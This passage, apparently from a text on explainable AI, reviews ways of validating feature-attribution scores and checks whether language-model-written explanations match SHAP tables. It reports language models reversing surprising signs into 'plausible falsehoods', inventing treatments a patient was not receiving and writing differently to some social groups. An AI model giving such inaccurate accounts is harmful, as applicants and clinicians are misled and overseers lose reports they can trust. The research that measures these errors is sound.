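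The test on tables therefore shows which method best predicts the effect of a small decrease, but not whether Shapley values correctly divide the difference between her score and the average. Deleting one body part at a time has the same weakness as CIU. If either of two parts is enough to identify a species, the "right" importance of both is zero.

Kernel SHAP's 0.007 on time series may also be partly due to the set-up. Kernel SHAP was run with every point on the outline as a separate feature and, to save computation, with a small set of averaged cases as its baseline. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues mention both as possible causes.

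### Models with a known formula

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, read the right answer directly from the model. All their models are sums of separate parts, like the earlier example

s = 0.6 × max(guarantor, collateral) + 0.3 × steady job

An applicant who has all three gets 0.6 from the first part and 0.3 from the second, and a correct explanation has to reproduce those contributions. If a part involves several features, Carmichael and Scheirer add up the method's scores for those features before comparing. They also convert the scores so that they mean the same thing across methods, which avoids penalising a method for its baseline. For example, they add the average contribution back to SHAP's scores, which are relative to an average.

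They tested five methods on 2,000 randomly generated formulas and on models trained on four real data sets: Boston house prices, COMPAS defendants, home-equity credit applications, and handwritten digits. For the real data, they measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 if the explanation has the right proportions and 1 if it is unrelated to the correct one. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on the three tabular data sets and 0.049 on the digits. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the random formulas, every method tended to get worse as the number of features and interactions grew.

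SHAP does well largely because of how it is defined. When a model is a sum of separate parts, exact Shapley values that treat features as independent give each part its contribution minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back. SHAP's remaining errors should therefore come from estimation. The test is useful for checking the software, but not for checking whether SHAP divides credit sensibly within a part. If the guarantor and the collateral belong to the same part, scores of 0.3 and 0.3 would pass, and so would 0.6 and 0.

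### Scrambling the model

A tester can also check an explanation method without knowing any right answers, because an explanation of a trained network should change when the tester destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random values, working back from the output, and recomputed its heatmaps after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, then compared the heatmaps with those of normally trained networks.

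Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods by scrambling layers of the network. Vanilla Gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers were scrambled. Those heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which cannot help a developer find a fault in the model.

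Scrambling the network's top layers disrupted the signs of the Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input scores almost immediately, but a person could still see the outline of the bird in the heatmap. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image stays visible even when the network has learned nothing, which makes visual inspection a particularly poor form of validation.

Later work found faults in the checks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that their results depend on the images. When the images contained several objects and the network had to identify only one, guided backpropagation passed too. This may be because, in an image of a single object, a heatmap has little besides that object to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything.

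*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that heatmaps of random noise easily get high scores on these checks, because each set of noise differs from the last. The checks can also give a higher score to a heatmap that changes when scrambling has barely affected the network's output, although a faithful heatmap should then stay much the same. A useless method may therefore pass, and a method that fails on simple pictures may work on others.

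### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use explanations to predict the model's output. They turn each explanation method's results into one curve per feature. A partial dependence plot is already such a curve, because it shows the model's average output as one feature varies. For SHAP and LIME, they average the feature's scores across people with similar values of that feature. To predict the output for a new person, they read each curve at that person's value and add up the readings. They adjust only the overall level, so a good prediction has to come from the explanation and not from further training.

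Selbæk and Hammer measure success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the model's average output, and negative for anything worse. On 13 real data sets with four types of model, SHAP averaged 0.798, accumulated local effects (which measures small changes around real cases) 0.713, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540. When they shuffled the values along each curve, all four methods scored below zero, so the score does depend on what the explanation contains. LIME scored low partly because its curves were on the wrong scale. When each curve was multiplied by a fitted constant, LIME rose to 0.762 and SHAP to 0.823.

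A low score does not always mean a bad explanation. Take again the lender that approves anyone with a guarantor or collateral, and suppose that half its applicants have each, independently of the other. The average output is 0.75. Having a guarantor adds 0.25 to that average and lacking one subtracts 0.25, and the same goes for collateral. Adding up the curves gives these predictions:

| Applicant has | Model's output | Prediction from the curves |
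|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| Only one | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, no sum of single-feature curves can do better than partial dependence curves. Even the best sum is limited when the effect of one feature depends on another. In one example with two features, the best pair of curves has an R² of 0.67. Knowing this maximum lets a tester separate the faults of an explanation from the limits of adding up curves. But the proof does not hold when features are related, as they usually are in real data. With related features, 48 per cent of the results for the other three methods exceeded the supposed maximum.

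Related features cause a more serious problem. If a model uses only income, but tax paid carries almost the same information, an explanation that wrongly attributes its predictions to tax will reproduce them nearly as well as a correct one. Carmichael and Scheirer found that explanations that predicted the model's output accurately were not always the most faithful. The rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across their data sets and models. Because each curve averages over many people, a high R² also does not validate the scores sent to any one applicant.

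Selbæk and Hammer also tested the measures themselves. They added increasing amounts of noise to the explanation curves, or shuffled them, and counted how often each measure gave the original a better score.

| Measure | Correct choices, all kinds of damage | Correct choices, shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98% | 100% |
| R² of the rebuilt predictions | 97% | 99% |
| Infidelity | 74% | 35% |
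| Sparseness | 35% | 29% |
| Complexity | 32% | 28% |

Sparseness and complexity measure how much an explanation's scores concentrate on a few features. Noise tends to exaggerate one feature at the expense of the rest, so the damaged explanation looks simpler and rates better on these metrics. Infidelity did well against noise but usually rated shuffled curves above the originals, even though shuffling attaches the right sizes to the wrong feature values. These failures are convincing evidence against the metrics because the undamaged explanation was certainly better. The successes are weaker evidence in their favor, since random damage is easier to detect than a plausible error such as crediting tax instead of income.

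### A high score for a feature with no link to the outcome

Haufe and colleagues think the problem arises before any of these tests, because researchers typically invent an algorithm and then look for uses for it, without formally stating what question its scores are meant to answer. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, never defined which features LIME should highlight, so there is no independent standard for judging whether LIME is wrong.

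One example from Haufe and colleagues is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so the model has to correct for age. If a patient's reading is 150 and the normal value for her age is 140, only the excess of 10 matters. Although old and young people are equally likely to have the disease, the model therefore needs her age. They call such a feature a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature.

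The simplest version has two features and an outcome y. The second feature, x₂, is independent of y, and the first is

x₁ = y − x₂

The best model, x₁ + x₂, equals y exactly. It gives both features a weight of 1, even though x₂ alone carries no information about y. Haufe and colleagues list many methods that give suppressors such as x₂ a non-zero score, including LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient. Perturbation tests don't catch this, because removing x₂ makes the predictions worse.

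A doctor who sees a high score for age might wrongly conclude either that age is a risk factor or that the model is faulty. A high score for gender in a hiring model could mean that the model discriminates, or that it is correcting another feature for differences between men and women. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a minimum condition called the statistical association property, under which a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

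Whether the score for age is an error depends on which ground truth the doctor needs. The score is true of the model, since changing only the age on the patient's record would change the output. It misleads her only if she takes it as a fact about the disease. The condition also seems too strict as a general rule. Suppose there are two equally common countries, and a payment is fraudulent exactly when the card's country differs from the shop's. Neither the card's country nor the shop's is associated with fraud on its own, so the condition would forbid a score for either, even though together they determine fraud completely.

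Haufe and colleagues want developers to first ask what people need to know, then define that as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. Pattern is one method that meets their condition in the example. It compares a linear model's output with each feature separately. The output in the example is y, which is unrelated to x₂, so x₂ gets a score of zero.

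### What influence scores cannot guarantee

Some methods cannot answer certain questions, however carefully anyone validates them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

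An example with a single feature shows the idea behind the proof. Two lenders estimate the chance of repayment from debt alone. Both give the applicant 42 per cent and both give 61 per cent on average, so completeness fixes both scores for her debt at −0.19. But the lenders' curves can slope in opposite directions at her level of debt and still have the same average. If she repaid £1,000, the first lender's estimate might rise while the second's might fall, so she cannot tell from the score whether repaying would raise or lower her estimate.

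Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of features and any two ways the model might behave near the applicant's values. Suppose that someone uses the score to decide whether the model has behaviour A or behaviour B. Let specificity be the probability of correctly recognising A, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising B, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

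Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule based only on the score can be guaranteed to do better.

The theorem applies only if the type of model can represent functions made of several joined straight pieces, as neural networks can. The features must also be continuous, or at least have more than a few possible values, and the baseline must include values outside the range the person is asking about.

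The theorem has a limited scope. A score can be a reliable guide if the model is known to be linear, and the gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME and CIU, because they don't guarantee completeness. Anyone with access to the model can also lower the debt by £1,000 and run the model again, an approach Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The theorem also doesn't invalidate Shapley values as comparisons with the average, and the −0.19 is correct in that sense.

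A lender may not need a guarantee against the worst case if explanations work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight data sets, with ten neural networks for each. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. LIME and the gradient methods could do better on simple tables, but no method they tried was much better than chance on images.

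The theorem relies on flexible models, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a proof that scoring each feature separately also fails on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

### Do results on synthetic cases carry over?

Selbæk and Hammer's experiments show the risk of choosing a method on synthetic data. Partial dependence outperformed SHAP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, though only by 0.005 on average. On the real data, SHAP did better on 12 of 13 data sets, by an average of 0.096. The synthetic designs were unrepresentative in the most important respect because their features were independent.

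A method's score also depends on how the benchmark defines the right answer. SHAP was almost perfect on Carmichael and Scheirer's tables, while Kernel SHAP was second to last on those of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. A benchmark result is therefore of little use to a lender unless the benchmark's right answer matches the question loan applicants ask.

An explanation method's failures on synthetic tests may carry over to ordinary models better than its successes. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that cannot explain a simple sum should not be expected to explain an ordinary neural network, which has many more interactions. Haufe and colleagues also consider synthetic data most useful for exposing faults. But more complex models are not always harder to explain. In Carmichael and Scheirer's results, LIME had a larger error on sums of smooth curves than on sums of small neural networks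 for all three tabular datasets (0.949 versus 0.193 on the home-equity data).

A lender could make such a test more relevant by generating artificial applicants whose features are related in the same way as those of its real applicants, and training the same type of model on them. The lender would have good reason to reject an influence method that failed, but if the method succeeded, the lender still wouldn't know whether its real model had learned a similar kind of rule.

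### Using a readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin's solution is to avoid the problem by using readable models for high-stakes decisions. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, whereas even one error may be too many in a high-stakes decision. It also says that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model. As an example of an unsuitable use of a black box, it describes how Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires.

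If a lender uses a short weighted sum, the explanation is the calculation itself. It shows how the model works, but not whether each input is related to the outcome in the world. Even with a model as simple as x₁ + x₂, a reader may wrongly conclude that x₂ is related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues make this objection to readable models in general.

The other objection is that readable models may be less accurate. Selbæk and Hammer measured this with AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

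| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Readable model that adds one smooth curve per feature | 0.900 |
| Predictions rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Out of 1,000 such pairs, the black boxes ordered about 17 more correctly than the model made of curves. Selbæk and Hammer think this counts somewhat against Rudin. A user of the black box keeps the extra accuracy, and the explanation conveys nearly as much about the task as the readable model would.

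However, they attribute the black boxes' advantage to interactions between features, which their rebuilt predictions cannot include. When a black box refuses someone whom the readable model would have approved, the reason is therefore likely to be an interaction that such an explanation leaves out. The combination that Selbæk and Hammer favour would work worst for that applicant.

Their estimate of the performance lost by using a readable model is also narrow. It relies on AUC, which applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, so it covers eight of the 13 data sets, none of which concerns lending. They excluded the German credit data because most of its columns were yes-or-no variables, for which their method cannot distinguish between explanations. They tried only one flexible kind of readable model, but a version that allowed a few interactions might have closed some of the gap. Averaging four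 types of black box also hides how well the best one did. And a model with one curve per feature may not be easy to read, since one of the data sets has 57 features.

A lender can train both kinds of model on its own past loans and compare them on loans not used in training, so it doesn't have to rely on these averages. Rudin's rule would require this comparison before the lender used a black box.

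## Do the plot, the text and the numbers say the same thing?

A lender that keeps using a black-box model can compute one set of influence scores for a loan refusal and present it as a table, a chart and a paragraph. It is easier to check that these three match than to check that the scores are faithful to the model, because the chart and the paragraph can be compared directly with the table.

Some differences between plots, text and numbers are harmless, and Dhar and colleagues treat adding a short text or a confidence score as a design choice. But an omission can mislead readers, so it helps to know which claims each form can express.

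### What each form shows

| Claim | Table of scores | Bar chart | SHAP beeswarm plot | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which features | Every feature in the table | Usually only the largest scores | Usually only the largest average scores | Only the features it names |
| Direction | Plus or minus sign | Side of the zero line | Side of the zero line, for each person | Words such as "lowered" |
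| Order | Follows from the sizes | Length of the bars | Average order over many people | "Most important", or the order of mention |
| Size | Exact, apart from rounding | Approximate, unless the bars have labels | Approximate | Usually vague ("slightly") or missing |
| Baseline | Missing without a caption or an extra row | A zero line, but no comparison group | A zero line, but no comparison group | Missing unless a sentence names it |
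| Uncertainty | Missing without an extra column | Missing without error bars | Missing | Usually missing |

A beeswarm plot shows many people at once, with a row for each feature and a dot in each row for each person. A dot's position shows the person's Shapley value for that feature, and its colour shows whether the person's value for the feature is high or low. The rows usually run from the largest average absolute Shapley value to the smallest.

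In the lender's weighted sum from earlier, income has the largest weight, so it would probably be in the top row. But a bar chart of the applicant's scores against average applicants would show no bar for income, because her income score is zero. Both plots would be right, since the bar chart describes only her and the other plot describes everybody. The spread of the dots shows how much people differ, though it is easy to mistake for uncertainty. It would be there even if every score were exact.

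The baseline is easy to overlook. If the table and the paragraph use different baselines, they can give different main reasons for the same decision, even though both are correct.

Software that writes explanations can mix baselines in this way. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave language models a rejected applicant's SHAP scores and the average values of accepted applicants. One resulting letter contrasts a 48-month loan with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. If the SHAP scores used the usual baseline, the average over the training data, the letter compared the applicant with approved applicants but ranked her features by comparison with the training average.

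### Checking a paragraph against its table

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, introduced an automatic check for narratives, which are texts that put influence scores into words. It has three steps:

1. A language model receives the narrative and a list of features, but not the scores. For each feature in the narrative, it records the rank, sign and value that the text implies. If the text gives no value, that entry stays blank.
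2. An ordinary program compares the entries with the table. The feature with the largest score, ignoring signs, has rank 1.
3. The program calculates separate accuracies for ranks, signs and values.

Each accuracy is

correct entries / (features in the narrative − blank entries)

Papers on narratives call this faithfulness, but they mean faithfulness to the table, not to the model.

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with approved applicants and sends her this paragraph: "Your savings (0.2) weighed most heavily against you, followed by your income (0.5). Your credit history (0.9) also counted against you." The check gives these results:

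| Feature | Score | Rank in table / text | Sign in table / text | Value in table / text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.12 | 1 / 2 | − / − | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Savings | −0.08 | 2 / 1 | − / − | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Credit history | +0.03 | 3 / 3 | + / − | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Accuracy | | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The paragraph puts savings ahead of income, which counts as two rank errors because both features are in the wrong place. It also presents her credit history as a reason against her, when it helped. The second mistake is more likely to harm her, since she might spend months trying to improve a history that is already nearly perfect, but the accuracies don't reflect this difference.

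They also ignore the missing baseline. The paragraph doesn't mention approved applicants, so she may assume that the lender compared her with the average applicant. With that baseline, savings are the strongest reason against her. Whether the sentence is true therefore depends on the baseline, which the check doesn't score.

Ranking features by size alone can also cause a correct text to be marked wrong. Against average applicants, her credit history has the largest score (+0.12), but a letter about a refusal would naturally begin with her savings (−0.06). The extracting model might then give savings rank 1, which the program would count as an error. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the writing models to rank features regardless of sign.

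Results from different papers aren't always comparable, because researchers score omissions differently. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts an unstated value as correct. If a paragraph gives one value correctly, one wrongly and one not at all, its value accuracy is 1/2 by the 2024 formula and 2/3 by the 2026 one. The 2026 paper also averages rank, sign and value accuracy into one number. The loan paragraph scores 0.67, and so does a paragraph with every rank and value correct but every sign reversed.

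### How much of the score does the text cover?

A paragraph can pass a check of rank, sign and value and still leave out most of the explanation. For example, "Your income (0.5) counted against you most" gets all three right but doesn't mention savings.

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, measure such omissions in a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A language model writes the explanation from SHAP scores, medical reference knowledge and the patient's notes. Coverage is the share of the total score, ignoring signs, that belongs to features the text mentions:

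coverage = Σ |φᵢ| over the features mentioned / Σ |φᵢ| over all the features counted

For the loan applicant, the denominator is 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.23. A paragraph that mentions only income covers 52 per cent, and one that mentions income and savings covers 87 per cent. The faulty paragraph covers 100 per cent, because a feature counts as covered even if the text reverses its direction. Coverage therefore has to be reported alongside the three accuracies.

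The NEURON narratives had an average coverage of 94.2 per cent, but that figure leaves out some of what moved the prediction. Chandrasekaran and colleagues counted only the top features with a score of at least 0.01, and they excluded the embeddings, which are strings of numbers that encode the patient's diagnoses and that clinicians can't interpret. If embeddings made up half of a patient's total score, a text with 94 per cent coverage would account for less than half of that total. The average also comes from 30 runs on the same patient data, so we can learn little from it about how coverage varies between patients.

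### How accurate are the narratives?

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested four language models from 2024 on predictions about football matches, credit applicants and students. Each model received the four largest SHAP scores for a case, with the feature values, averages and descriptions, and wrote about ten sentences. Between 96 and 99.6 per cent of the signs were correct. Ranks were correct less often, from about 82 per cent of the time for Llama 3 to over 90 per cent for GPT-4o.

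A shorter prompt with the same data but fewer rules reduced rank accuracy from 82–93 per cent to 64–80 per cent, and sign accuracy from 96–99 per cent to 77–92 per cent.

The researchers also wrote 60 narratives themselves. About 95 per cent of the ranks they gave were correct, but they made more errors in the values than any of the language models did. Some of these errors may have come from rounding, since the writers had instructions to avoid long decimals and the formula requires an exact match.

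Van den Bulck and colleagues set a harder test by explaining only unfavourable decisions. They trained models on data about credit, employment, school performance and law school, and chose 100 people from each data set. Five language models then wrote a letter to each person based on the three largest SHAP scores. The percentages below are averages over the four data sets.

| Writing model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
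|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

In a letter with three features, GPT-4o mini reversed the direction of nearly one on average. The small models copied values well, which makes these errors harder to notice, because a reader who sees her own income and savings stated correctly has some reason to trust the rest of the letter.

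Three of these papers come from the University of Antwerp, share an author and use much the same check, so their results don't confirm each other as independent studies would.

### Signs that seem wrong

Language models make many of these errors when a score conflicts with common sense. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues showed this by giving the models false tables, in which they had reversed every sign and the order of the features. If the models had copied these tables with their usual error rate, about 4 per cent of the signs they reported would have matched the original scores by accident. Between 15 and 31 per cent matched, because the models had often changed the false signs back.

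In the student data, the models most often restored the original sign for past failures. The false table listed earlier failed classes as a reason to expect success, and the models wrote the opposite. That happened to make the text true, but the same habit turns a correct but surprising score in a genuine table into a false statement. He and Martens found a case where a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, yet the narrative described it as a disadvantage.

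Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements "plausible falsehoods". In 86 per cent of the sign errors, a letter gave a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the German credit data, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these features correctly.

For a third of the students, none of the top three features supported the decision. In these cases, explanations from two of the language models presented strengths as weaknesses, citing past difficulties in the records of students who had never failed a class.

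Such errors can also hide faults in the black box. If the black box has learned something absurd, a surprising sign may be the first clue. If the narrative replaces that sign with a sensible one, its readers lose the clue, although a developer or auditor with the table can still find it.

Measures of how natural a text sounds don't catch the problem. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a sentence predictable. If the model gives the N words or word parts of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

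perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

They measured the perplexity of the background claims in a narrative, such as "scoring goals is a key factor", which aren't in the SHAP table. When they rewrote 47 of these claims by hand to sound unreasonable, perplexity fell for only five. But it didn't rise consistently for the narratives based on false tables, and it fell for two of the four models, probably because the models had found reasonable-sounding arguments for the false directions. He and Martens got similarly uninformative results and dropped the measure.

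Comparing a narrative with a correct one written by a person doesn't work well either. A common measure of similarity in meaning, which is 1 for identical texts, fell by at most 0.011 on average when the table was false. The two texts still mentioned the same features and values, and reversing a direction changes only a few words.

### Who receives the wrong explanations?

Van den Bulck and colleagues also tested whether errors were more common for some social groups. They found 19 significant differences in accuracy, all in the three less accurate models. Most came from the feature values rather than from a person's stated sex or age.

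In a survey of employees in Saudi Arabia, having one to five years of work experience always improved the prediction. GPT-4o mini reported the opposite effect in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated longer experience as better. In the test group, 53 per cent of women and 26 per cent of men had one to five years of experience. As a result, the sign GPT-4o mini gave for the most important feature was correct for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men. It was also correct less often for younger employees, and relabelling them as older barely changed this.

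Hiding sex and age from the writing model doesn't solve this problem, because the work experience stays in the data. It also made one of GPT-4o mini's errors more frequent. The model replaced an employee's real number of outside job offers with the most common number among accepted employees in 20 of 38 cases when it couldn't see sex and age, compared with 6 when it could.

Letters with accurate scores can still treat people differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that gender and race had played no role in the decision to 38 per cent of non-white law school applicants and 12 per cent of white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their figure fell to 10 per cent. The statement was true, but it took up space in a letter limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 14.7 per cent of the features outside the top three when the model was given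 their race, and 28 per cent when it was not.

Tone differed too. GPT-4.1 wrote less positive letters to boys than to girls, and the difference disappeared when it didn't know their sex.

Only the two most accurate models, used without the protected attributes, showed no significant differences between groups. But with 100 people per data set, the test could have missed smaller differences. A lender that wants to rule these out for its own applicants would need to test more letters and check their tone and coverage as well as their accuracy.

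### Using one model to correct another

A program that detects errors in a narrative can also send the text back for correction. In a system built by He and Martens, one language model writes the narrative, a second extracts its claims, and an ordinary program compares these claims with the SHAP table. The first model then receives a list of the errors and revises the narrative.

At the start, about 30 of the 100 narratives, which came from five data sets, contained an error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, six faulty narratives remained after one rewrite and three after two. In a longer, ten-round experiment, most models improved little after the second rewrite.

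The best kind of feedback depended on the model. Claude did best when the feedback identified only the wrong feature and whether the error was in its rank, sign or value. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with specific instructions on what to change, which left errors in five of its narratives, compared with 14 after the brief feedback.

Adding a model that suggested style improvements undid much of the benefit. With Claude, 28 narratives were faulty at the end, hardly fewer than at the start, and with Mistral Medium, 47 were. The style model recommended grouping similar features, which changed their order, and sometimes suggested reversing a direction to make the story more sensible. A lender that edits its letters for style should therefore run the check after the last edit.

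The extracting model also makes mistakes, especially with ranks. If a text describes one feature's effect as "slight" and another's as "minor", it is unclear which is larger. He and Martens had five models vote on each extraction. This reduced the number of reported errors in most of their tests, but it made DeepSeek's results worse because DeepSeek extracted better than the models that could outvote it. The clearer solution was to state the ranks in the text, as some rewrites did with phrases such as "second most impactful", which also remove the ambiguity for human readers.

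Missed errors are more serious than false alarms. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested for missed errors with 60 narratives based on tables whose scores they had shuffled, and the check flagged all 60. It wrongly flagged one of the 53 narratives they judged correct. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a different extracting model and found that it read 94 of 100 letters without a mistake.

The check missed none of the 60 narratives in the shuffled-table test, but the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 5 per cent. Shuffling also tends to produce several errors in one narrative, and the check had to find only one of them, so a text with a single reversed sign is harder to catch.

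This affects the finding that three narratives in 100 were faulty. He and Martens used the same extraction step to guide the rewriting and to measure its success, so any error the extracting model missed would have stayed in the narrative and not been counted. They inspected the narratives the check flagged, but not the many more that passed.

### Fixed templates

A lender can avoid most of these errors by not using a language model. A template is a sentence with gaps that an ordinary program fills from the table:

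"Compared with approved applicants, your [feature] of [value] [raised/lowered] your score by [size]."

The program sorts the features by the size of their scores, writes "lowered" for a negative score and "raised" for a positive one, and copies the numbers. For the refused applicant, the result could be: "Compared with approved applicants, your income of 0.5 lowered your score by 0.12, your savings of 0.2 lowered it by 0.08, and your credit history of 0.9 raised it by 0.03." This version gets every rank, sign and value right, and it includes the size of each effect and the baseline, which the earlier paragraph left out.

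A template can still contain a mistake that appears in every letter. For example, SHAP scores for the two possible outcomes have opposite signs. If the lender's model predicts the risk of default, a positive score counts against the applicant, and a programmer who overlooks this will reverse the direction of each factor's effect. But anyone who compares a few letters with their tables will find the mistake, whereas a language model's errors vary from letter to letter.

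Templates also produce stiff text, and they can't explain a surprising result. "Having no checking account raised your score" may be correct, but the applicant will wonder why. A language model can generate a reason, but the table doesn't show whether that reason is right.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues combined the two approaches. Ordinary code wrote the passages about the main features, their values and their effects, and a language model used these to write a summary. The model added outside information despite explicit rules against it. In some runs, a small model wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the data showed the patient was not. Code-written passages therefore prevent such errors in a letter only if they reach the reader unchanged. The lender could send the template sentences as they are and mark any added commentary as general background.

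He and Martens have some indirect evidence for fixed wording. They compared correction instructions written by a program with versions condensed by a language model. The program's wording led to more accurate narratives in five of ten comparisons and the condensed wording in three, with two ties. The difference is too small to show that templates are better, but condensing the instructions with a language model had no clear benefit either.

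### Texts written from a picture of the plot

Some language models accept images, so a user can upload a chart and ask for an explanation. The model then has to read the scores from the picture before describing them, which can introduce errors. It can easily distinguish the longer bar when the scores are −0.12 and −0.08, but it may get the order wrong when two bars differ by only 0.005. It also can't recover features that the chart leaves out.

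The baseline is a bigger problem. A chart with a zero line but no caption doesn't show whether the lender used average or approved applicants as the baseline, so any baseline the model gives is a guess. Colours can also mislead. In the SHAP software's default bar chart, red means that a feature raised the output, but in its beeswarm plot, red means that a person's value for the feature was high. A red dot to the left of the beeswarm plot's zero line is therefore a high value that lowered the output, and someone who reads red as "raised" will get the direction wrong.

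A tester should compare a text written from a chart image with the table behind the chart, because the text may match the model's misreading of the chart. Asking the model to list the features, signs and approximate scores before it writes also helps to locate errors. If the list is wrong, the model misread the chart. If the list is right but the text is wrong, the error arose in the writing. A lender that has the table can skip the image and use the numbers directly. Images make more sense for an auditor who has received only a printed report.

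### When all three forms repeat the same error

The check assumes the table is correct, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a software fault changes the applicant's income score from −0.12 to +0.12. The chart then shows the income bar on the favourable side, and a narrative that matches the table describes her income as an advantage. If a language model treated this as implausible and wrote that her income had lowered her score, its statement about the lender's model would be correct, but the check would count it as an error.

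That fault is detectable because the scores now sum to +0.07 instead of −0.17. If the software instead swapped the scores for income and account age, the sum would still be −0.17. The table, chart and paragraph would all give the age of her account as the main reason for the refusal. She might then wait for her account to get older, although the same improvement in income would raise her score four times as much.

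## Does a model's own account agree with its influence scores?

A table, a chart and a paragraph based on the same influence scores can all repeat the same error. A language model can provide a second source, because it can make a prediction itself and then write down its reasons. A tester can compute influence scores for that prediction separately. If the model's account and the scores point to the same features, that could be evidence that both are right, provided that they don't share their errors.

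### A written reason and a highlighted region

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system trained to answer questions about photographs, write a short justification for each answer and highlight part of the image. For one plate of food, it answered that the meal was not healthy. Its justification mentioned a hot dog and toppings, and it highlighted the hot dog.

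The sentence depended on the highlight. The system first weighted each square of a 14-by-14 grid over the image, then wrote the sentence from the weighted image, the question and its own answer. If the squares showing the hot dog had high weights, the sentence would probably mention it, whether or not the hot dog had affected the answer.

Park and colleagues judged both parts by how closely they resembled people's explanations, which doesn't test whether they are true of the system. The part of the system that chose the answer had its own set of weights, which had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the regions people had marked. The highlights matched those regions more closely, with a correlation of 0.34.

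Models that take in several data types raise a related problem. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a model that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and a doctor's notes. One influence method highlights the lungs, and another highlights the word "cough". The two explanations are consistent with each other, but the model may have used only the notes. A clinician could wrongly conclude that the image had confirmed the diagnosis.

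Agarwal proposes replacing one data type with a neutral input, such as a blank image, and requiring that

ΔE ≥ α × Δf − β

where Δf is the change in the model's output, ΔE is the change in the explanation for that data type, and α and β are constants. This catches an explanation that hides a real dependence on the X-ray. It doesn't catch the misleading heatmap, because if blanking the X-ray has no effect, Δf is zero and any ΔE satisfies the formula. Agarwal's text also asks for ΔE to be near zero in that case, but the formula doesn't require it.

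Agarwal also asks for stability across data types, meaning that a tiny change to the image should barely change the explanation for either the image or the text. In one example, slightly changing a photograph did not change the model's caption, which described a white dog lying next to a bicycle, but it changed the explanation so much that the concept "memes" ranked above "puppy". A method that gives the same explanation for every input would pass this test perfectly. Agarwal proposes these requirements without benchmark results.

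### Asking language models which features matter

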